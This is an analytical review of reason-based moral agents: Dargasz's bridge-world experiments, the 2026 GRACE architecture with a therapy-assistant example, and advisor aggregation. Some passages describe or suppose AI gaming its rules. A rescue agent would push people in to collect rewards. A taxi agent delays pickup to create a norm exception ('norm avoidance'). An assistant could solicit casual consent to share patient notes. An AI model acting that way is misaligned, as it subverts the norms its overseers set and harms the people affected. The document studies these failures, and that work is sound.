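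Dargasz grants that training on varied drowning times could prevent this kind of overfitting. But Rodriguez-Soto's algorithm assumes that each action has one possible outcome, so a fair test would need a different reward method, which Dargasz leaves to future work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about moral rewards in general. The protection against overfitting comes from an explicit ranking, which Dargasz acknowledges the normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues also has.

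### Random outcomes and the fixed ranking

Dargasz next tested the RBAMA, without retraining it, in worlds with random outcomes. A collision now knocked the other person in only half the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. Every episode began in the dilemma. (The appendix lists these worlds as 9 by 9 grids with three bridges, while the main text says that only the randomness was new.)

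At a drowning risk of 0.1 per step, the agent made 761 rescues and 456 pushes in 1,000 episodes. At a risk of 0.3, it made 413 rescues and 450 pushes. It rushed across the bridge every time, as its ranking requires.

Dargasz suggests that people may object more strongly to the ranking at a risk of 0.3, where most rescues fail. But whether rushing was a mistake also depends on how many rescues would succeed if the agent waited. Suppose that waiting one step clears the bridge, as it did in the main test, but the person in the water must survive that extra step. Waiting would then reduce the 761 rescues at a risk of 0.1 to about 685, and the 413 at 0.3 to about 289. Rushing therefore gains about 76 rescues at 0.1 and 124 at 0.3, with about 450 pushes in each case, so the case for rushing is stronger at 0.3 even though more rescues fail.

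Even these gains are probably overestimated. The agent tends to rescue the nearest person first, so after pushing someone into the water, it loses time rescuing them. That person might also drown, and the results do not show how many people drowned this way.

The level of risk cannot affect the agent's decision, because its labels and ranking are the same at every level. Dargasz treats this as a significant limitation but also defends it as a form of moral robustness, on the grounds that a morally trivial change should not produce a morally important change in behaviour. When the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.11, the RBAMA kept rushing across, with 719 rescues and 458 pushes. An agent trained on rewards might switch from waiting to rushing somewhere in that range.

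Dargasz didn't run a reward-trained agent in these worlds, so the switch is hypothetical, though agents that maximise an expected total can behave this way. The larger problem is that an agent that would do the same thing at a risk of 0.01 and 0.9 satisfies only half of Dargasz's definition of moral robustness, which requires changes in behaviour to be proportionate to changes in circumstances.

In one of several remedies Dargasz proposes, the agent could treat a rescue as good enough once its expected return passes a threshold, which would let the agent wait when there is time. But this threshold would lie outside the reason theory, so the agent would detect no conflict and count itself as fulfilling both duties. Onlookers would see it standing still but could not tell why from its rules.

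In Horty's variable priority theories, rules can themselves settle the ranking, so the threshold can be part of a rule. The rule would rank not pushing first if some safe action keeps the expected return of the rescue above the threshold, and rescuing first otherwise. The agent would still switch at some point, but people could read the rule and dispute it. Dargasz argues that the judge should set the threshold, since it is a moral choice and not a technical one.

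Using expected return is a problem because it mixes the chance of a rescue with its speed. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.9, a certain rescue on the seventh step is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, while a 50% chance of rescue on the next step is worth 0.5. A threshold on return would barely distinguish the two, though they are very different for the person in the water. A threshold on the probability of arriving in time would make more sense.

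The neatest proposal is to split the duty to rescue into a duty to reach people before they drown, which would rank above the duty not to push, and a duty to reach them quickly, which would rank below it. The agent would then wait if there was time and push only if there wasn't. To do this, it would need to estimate how long people can stay afloat. The duty to reach them in time would also have to leave several actions open, whereas a moral goal in the current architecture leaves only one.

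### Moving the obstacle

Other tests had two bridges, with a person standing permanently on the left one. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, and it learned to go straight through this person. With the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. A delivery network trained with the shield on learned to use the right bridge, and the agent then made 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone.

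Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge and compared the two kinds of agent over 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Retraining after the move | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBAMA | None | 1,000 | 438 |
| RBAMA | Risk predictor | 586 | 0 |
| RBAMA | Risk predictor and delivery network | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-trained | None | 477 | 195 |
| Reward-trained | New weight and full retraining | 1,000 | 0 |

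The 438 pushes are the most damaging result for the RBAMA. It detected no conflict in any of these episodes, because nobody was drowning and its only relevant duty was not to push. Its reasoning was fine, but the risk predictor had been trained only on cases where somebody blocked the left bridge, so the shield let the agent onto the right one. Dargasz describes the agent as strictly bound to the obligations it derives, but this holds only as far as the learned risk predictor is accurate.

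Retraining only the risk predictor stopped the pushes, but the delivery network still steered the agent toward the right bridge. When the agent started on the northern shore, it wandered into the water. The 414 failed deliveries are close to the 438 earlier pushes, which suggests that in both tests the agent went wrong nearly every time it had to cross.

Dargasz presents selective retraining as an advantage of having separate networks. It helped little here, since both of the relevant networks needed replacing. It helped more when the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge. Before the move, the RBAMA made 536 rescues in 537 episodes with somebody in the water. Afterwards it made only 99 in 396, because it kept heading for the old spot. Replacing only the rescue network fixed this, giving 417 rescues in 396 such episodes (presumably because some people fell in twice).

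The reward-trained agent fell from 877 rescues in 877 episodes to 61 in 791. It needed a new weight and complete retraining, after which it made 817 rescues in 817 episodes. The modular design therefore saved work, but the RBAMA's rescue network had also memorised where people fall in, the same fault Dargasz finds in the reward-trained agent. Learning the ranking from a judge protects only the ranking from overfitting. Dargasz notes that the networks could have learned to handle such changes if they had been trained on more varied maps.

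The RBAMA also handled a larger world, a 9 by 9 grid with three bridges and four people moving about. It made 1,000 deliveries, 568 rescues in 577 episodes with somebody in the water, and 40 pushes in 40 conflicts. There are no figures for the reward-trained agent, because computing its weight took longer than the two-hour limit Dargasz set. This is a weakness of that algorithm, but a designer could still choose a weight by hand and train an agent with it, though without the guarantee.

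### From obligations to behaviour

The agent can also reason exactly as its judge does and still not behave as the judge requires. The judge is programmed to require that the agent stay off the bridge while anyone is on it, and that it rescue whoever fell in first. But the networks learned looser behavior from their rewards, so the agent steps onto the bridge as long as it doesn't run into anyone, and it rescues the nearest person first.

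The judge therefore keeps reporting violations, and the agent ignores a report when its reasoning already includes the duty in question. It must ignore these reports because the update would otherwise rank a rule above itself. But this means a human judge could correct which duties the agent accepts, but not how it carries them out.

Dargasz points out that an agent rewarded for each rescue would probably learn to push people into the water so that it could pull them out again, even with a flawless reason theory. To avoid this, Dargasz rewards the rescue network only when the last person leaves the water. Training episodes end at that point, so the agent cannot push somebody back in and collect the reward again.

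One proposed remedy is to learn the reward from human feedback, so that the judge shapes both the agent's reasoning and its behaviour. Another is to derive the reward from a formal specification of the duty in temporal logic, which describes how events may unfold over time. Dargasz expects the first to stay closer to what the judge has in mind, while the second might produce better strategies than a person would think of. Combining them seems sensible, and Dargasz suggests starting from a formal specification and refining it through feedback.

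Another problem is that an agent can neglect its delivery task even when it carries out its moral duty exactly as intended. In another test world, somebody is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent can take the shortest route to them or a slightly longer one that passes the delivery point. The RBAMA takes the shortest route because its rescue network doesn't take the package into account. The reward-trained agent does the same because its weight also gives moral rewards strict priority. Even when it starts right beside the delivery point, it walks around it, because delivering the package would end the episode before the rescue.

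Dargasz thinks the longer route is probably acceptable here, and that the agent should perhaps take it, since the agent was built to deliver packages. Dargasz proposes adding practical reasons to the reason theory and letting the judge rank them against moral ones. The agent would also need a label that distinguishes being stuck from drowning. Without one, a judge who ranked delivering the package above this rescue would also be ranking it above saving someone's life.

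## The 2026 extension to language models and the question of who judges

The bridge agents had six possible actions and received the morally relevant facts as ready-made labels. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to AI agents of almost any kind, including language models. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt". Dargasz and Baum are among the paper's five authors.

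### One policy or three modules

Most current agents make practical and moral decisions in a single function, which takes the agent's internal state and returns its next action. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem. They argue, without offering measurements, that as a result nobody can see the grounds for a decision, the agent's norms may fail in unfamiliar situations, the people affected have no definite place to object, and testers have to verify the whole system at once.

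Knoks and Slavkovik do not discuss the group's designs, but they find a similar fault in an agent that other researchers trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent's rewards, which were derived from demonstrations of good behaviour, mix points for the game with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral, because no part of the reward represents morality alone.

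GRACE divides the function among three modules. A moral module applies the reason theory and lists the permitted action types. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks a concrete action that serves its task. A guard then blocks the action if it fits none of the permitted types. The moral judge is now called the moral advisor, and it still reports what the agent should have done and why.

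### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model. They stress that they do not endorse the hasty use of AI in therapy. The assistant starts with two rules. If data X is sensitive, it should protect X, and if the patient expresses a wish X, it should follow X. The wish rule ranks higher. Because X is a variable, the privacy rule can cover an address, a diagnosis or a location, and the moral module fills in the item when it comes up.

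A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classes the patient's location as sensitive, so the privacy rule applies. An emergency call would disclose the location, so the assistant may not make one, and it does nothing. (The privacy rule doesn't require that much. The assistant could still talk to the patient, which a human therapist would surely try.)

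The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a third rule, to report any foreseeable harm, and ranks it above the privacy rule.

Later the same message arrives with a request not to intervene. Reporting outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes, because the first message included no such request. The 2024 agent would have chosen at random between reporting and respecting the patient's wishes. GRACE passes both options to the decision-making module, where the language model can consider how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether a call would help.

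This is better than chance, and it uses the probabilities that the bridge agents ignored. But it hands the hardest moral decision to the opaque part of the system, an arrangement that Jahn and colleagues object to. In their example, the model reports the danger because that best serves its goal of good therapy. A model trained to keep its users subscribed might not send them an ambulance. When there is time, referring the conflict to a person would fit the design better.

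The advisor could also settle the conflict with another correction that ranks reporting above wishes. Because the rules contain variables, that correction would rank every report of foreseeable harm above every wish. The assistant might then alert somebody about a patient who plans to get drunk and asks it not to tell. The advisor can avoid this by giving a narrower reason, such as foreseeable harm that threatens the patient's life, since a premise in GRACE can combine several facts.

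### What happens to privacy

If the assistant respects the request and reports nothing, the privacy rule does not apply again under Horty's definitions, even though the assistant no longer needs to disclose the patient's location.

The message triggers all three rules. If the assistant accepts the duty to respect the request, the duty to report conflicts with it and no longer binds the assistant. But the duty to report still defeats the lower-ranked privacy rule, as the impossible rescue does in the 2024 design, so the only duty left is to respect the request. The assistant would then be permitted to sell the patient's location to an advertiser while staying silent for the patient's sake.

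The worked example in an appendix by Jahn and colleagues has the same result. They note that protecting the location is compatible with respecting the request, but their final list of permitted action types contains only reporting and respecting the request.

Letting only accepted rules defeat others would restore privacy. But the ranking would then no longer have any effect, as in the bridge dilemma, and the advisor's correction would be lost.

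A related problem arises when duties do not conflict. Suppose a patient mentions a diagnosis and asks the assistant not to talk about their family. The assistant should keep the diagnosis secret and avoid talking about the family, so the moral module again lists two permitted action types. But as Jahn and colleagues describe the guard, it lets an action through if it fits at least one of them. An assistant that keeps the diagnosis secret could therefore still bring up the family. The 2024 shield avoided this by allowing only actions that fitted every accepted obligation.

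The moral module could solve both problems by passing on complete alternatives. In the crisis, one alternative would be to report the danger, and the other would be to respect the request and keep the location private. To build the second, the module would have to restore any lower-ranked duty compatible with respecting the request.

None of this has come up in practice, because Jahn and colleagues report no experiment. As evidence that the approach is feasible, they cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, "rbama" for reinforcement learning and "guardiance" for language models. They are developing a full open-source version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and increases computation, how reliably agents keep to their norms, and how well the system learns from real human advisors. No results from this evaluation seem to have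 appeared by early December 2026.

### Recognising reasons in free text

In the therapy example, Jahn and colleagues have the moral module infer the moral facts from what it observes, but they give no method for doing so, and both of their messages state the patient's plan outright. A patient who writes "you can give my Friday slot to someone else" might have such a plan, or might be going on holiday. The reporting rule applies when harm is "sufficiently foreseeable", and deciding what is sufficient is partly a moral judgement about how much risk justifies breaking confidentiality.

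In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes extracting such facts from raw observations as a long-term problem in AI and expects a solution to be a major advance. Current language models can probably already do much of this for text. But if a language model decides when harm is foreseeable, an opaque network makes a large part of the moral decision before the explicit reasoning begins. The moral module can still list the facts it inferred, so a reviewer could see that the danger was not among them, but not why.

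The advisor also has no good way to correct a miss. Suppose the assistant overlooks the hint about the Friday slot and does nothing. The advisor tells the assistant that it should have raised the alarm because harm was foreseeable. Since reporting was not on the moral module's list of permitted action types, the module attributes the error to its reason theory. But that theory already contains the reporting rule, so under Jahn and colleagues' procedure the module can only move the rule up the ranking, and the assistant will overlook the next hint in the same way.

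Any formal guarantee has the same limit. A proof might show that the assistant never ignores a danger it has recognised, but not that it recognises the dangers.

### What makes a taught reason sound

GRACE gives the advisor the final say over the agent's reasons. The advisor might be a user, an overseer, an expert committee, a set of principles from public deliberation, or a mixture of these. Dargasz similarly suggests a group of the system's stakeholders.

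Dargasz makes justifiability depend on sound reasoning and holds that this does not presuppose access to an ethical ground truth. A footnote explains sound reasoning as the capacity to make moral decisions grounded in valid normative reasons, so the difficulty is then to say what makes a reason valid.

If a reason is valid because the designated authority taught it, the authority cannot teach an invalid reason. The courier company's robot would then reason soundly when it walks past a drowning person, and so would a competitor's robot that stops to help. This is relativism, and calling an action justifiable would mean little more than saying that the robot obeyed its authority.

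If a reason is valid independently of the judge, then there are truths about reasons. This is the more plausible reading, and it need not defeat the project. Judges with very different theories can still agree that someone's drowning is a reason to rescue them, though they probably won't agree on whether to override a patient's request. For disputes like the second, the approach needs either a moral truth that no judge can demonstrate to the others' satisfaction or a fair way to decide without one.

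Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare two ways to choose the norms for AI systems. Epistocratic approaches defer to normative experts, while democratic approaches let the affected stakeholders decide. One argument for democracy is that it leads to better outcomes, and another is that it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion, whatever the outcomes. Steingrüber and Baum find significant problems with democratic approaches, particularly over coercion, and suspect that neither approach is enough alone. They favour hybrids that combine expert judgement, public participation and institutional safeguards against AI monopolies.

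Coercion is hard to avoid in the therapy case. Clinicians know more about how often such threats end in injury, and patients know what it is like when an ambulance arrives after they have confided in someone. If the patients vote and 60% want the assistant always to report, the other 40% will be confiding in an assistant that reports them against their will. They can switch to another assistant unless a single company supplies every assistant, so safeguards against monopoly matter.

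A fair vote can also go wrong, for example if a majority decides that some patients' secrets deserve no protection. The vote may give the advisor a legitimate claim to decide, but external justification requires the taught reasons to be sound, and a vote doesn't make them so. Dargasz's argument that the agent needs no ethical ground truth is therefore stronger as a point about legitimacy than about justification.

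### When advisors disagree

The moral module takes a single report from the advisor, containing the action, the action type the advisor expected instead, and the reason. A committee acting as advisor therefore has to settle its differences before it reports. Jahn and colleagues cite work by Baum and Marija Slavkovik on aggregation problems, but the architecture Jahn and colleagues propose includes no procedure for combining the members' views.

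A vote on the outcome would not settle which reason the assistant should learn. Suppose three advisors review the assistant's silence after the patient's request. One thinks it should have reported because the harm was foreseeable, another because the patient was a minor, and the third thinks silence was right. Two of the three favor reporting, but no reason has a majority. If the assistant learned the first reason, it would override any patient in foreseeable danger, whereas the second would lead it to override only minors.

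The advisors could vote on the ranking directly, but this can fail even if each of them is perfectly consistent.

| Advisor | Ranks highest | Ranks second | Ranks lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Privacy | Wishes | Reporting |
| Second | Wishes | Reporting | Privacy |
| Third | Reporting | Privacy | Wishes |

Two of the three put privacy above wishes, two put wishes above reporting, and two put reporting above privacy, so the majority's ranking is circular. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. GRACE requires a ranking without circles, but Jahn and colleagues don't explain what the moral module should do when feedback produces a circular one.

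*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) is more optimistic about voting. It models people's rankings as the output of a random process and finds that many well-known voting rules are suitable for automated decisions. The designer can then cite the properties of the chosen voting rule as reasons for a decision. But these are reasons to trust the vote, while a patient who asks why the assistant called an ambulance wants to hear about the danger they were in.

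Even full agreement might leave some conflicts unresolved. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that ethics experts could agree with certainty on the values and how to aggregate them, and still have several permissible formulas, because there is no precise exchange rate between the values. Respecting a patient's request and preventing harm may lack such a rate. GRACE can leave the two unranked, which is better than forcing an order. However, its ranking looks the same when nobody has considered the conflict yet, which is when asking the advisor would be most useful.

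### Weights and arguments in place of a ranking

Other researchers have built reason-based agents without a fixed ranking. Alcaraz and colleagues give each reason a weight and estimate the weights from cases whose correct verdicts are known. They use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of weights, keeps and recombines those that best reproduce the verdicts, and repeats. Other facts can change a reason's weight without being reasons themselves. An amplifier raises it, an attenuator lowers it, and an undercutter reduces it to zero.

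Suppose that in the therapy case privacy has a weight of 2, the patient's request 3 and the foreseeable harm 4. The assistant should not report, because privacy and the request together weigh 5. If the patient has already taken an overdose, this might amplify the harm to 8, and the assistant should report. If the patient is delirious, this might undercut the request, and the assistant should report because the harm outweighs privacy by 4 to 2. A fixed ranking of the three reasons cannot give all of these verdicts, because it never adds lesser reasons together.

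Weights are less convenient when one reason should win no matter how many others oppose it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that some principles might then need infinite weight. But for health care, it favors weights that let enough minor principles outweigh a major one. This counts against a strict ranking in the therapy example. David Streit, one of Alcaraz's co-authors, further develops a context-sensitive system of weights in a doctoral thesis and tests a learning agent based on it for accuracy and robustness.

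In the 2026 thesis, Alcaraz replaces the single judge with a debate among "avatars" about whether the situation creates an exception to a norm. Each avatar models the arguments that one stakeholder, such as the user or the manufacturer, would make. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that already stand defeat all of its attackers.

For the therapy assistant, the norm might be to keep the patient's location private. A clinician's avatar argues that the danger creates an exception, and the patient's avatar replies that the patient asked to be left alone. If the clinician's avatar answers that the patient is delirious, and no avatar rebuts this, the exception stands. If two arguments simply attack each other, a preference order among the stakeholders decides. The method therefore still uses a ranking, but only as a last resort, and it ranks stakeholders instead of reasons.

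The agent learns from these debates how many violations each action is likely to lead to. It minimises violations first and pursues its reward second. Alcaraz criticises supervisors that only filter actions, because an action that is permitted now can make a later violation unavoidable. Alcaraz does not discuss the group's designs, but the criticism applies to the 2024 shield.

In tests with a simulated taxi, the agent learned to do its job without violations. It also learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger, because it was then allowed to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, which means deliberately bringing about an exception so as not to have to comply with a norm. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved as intended in one of six small test cases, while the best of three countermeasures worked in all six.

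GRACE looks vulnerable to norm avoidance too, because a therapy assistant helps steer the conversation that its moral facts come from. In the example, the patient's wishes outrank privacy. If sharing the patient's notes would make its task easier, the assistant could ask in passing whether the patient minds, and a casual "go ahead" would count as the patient's wish.
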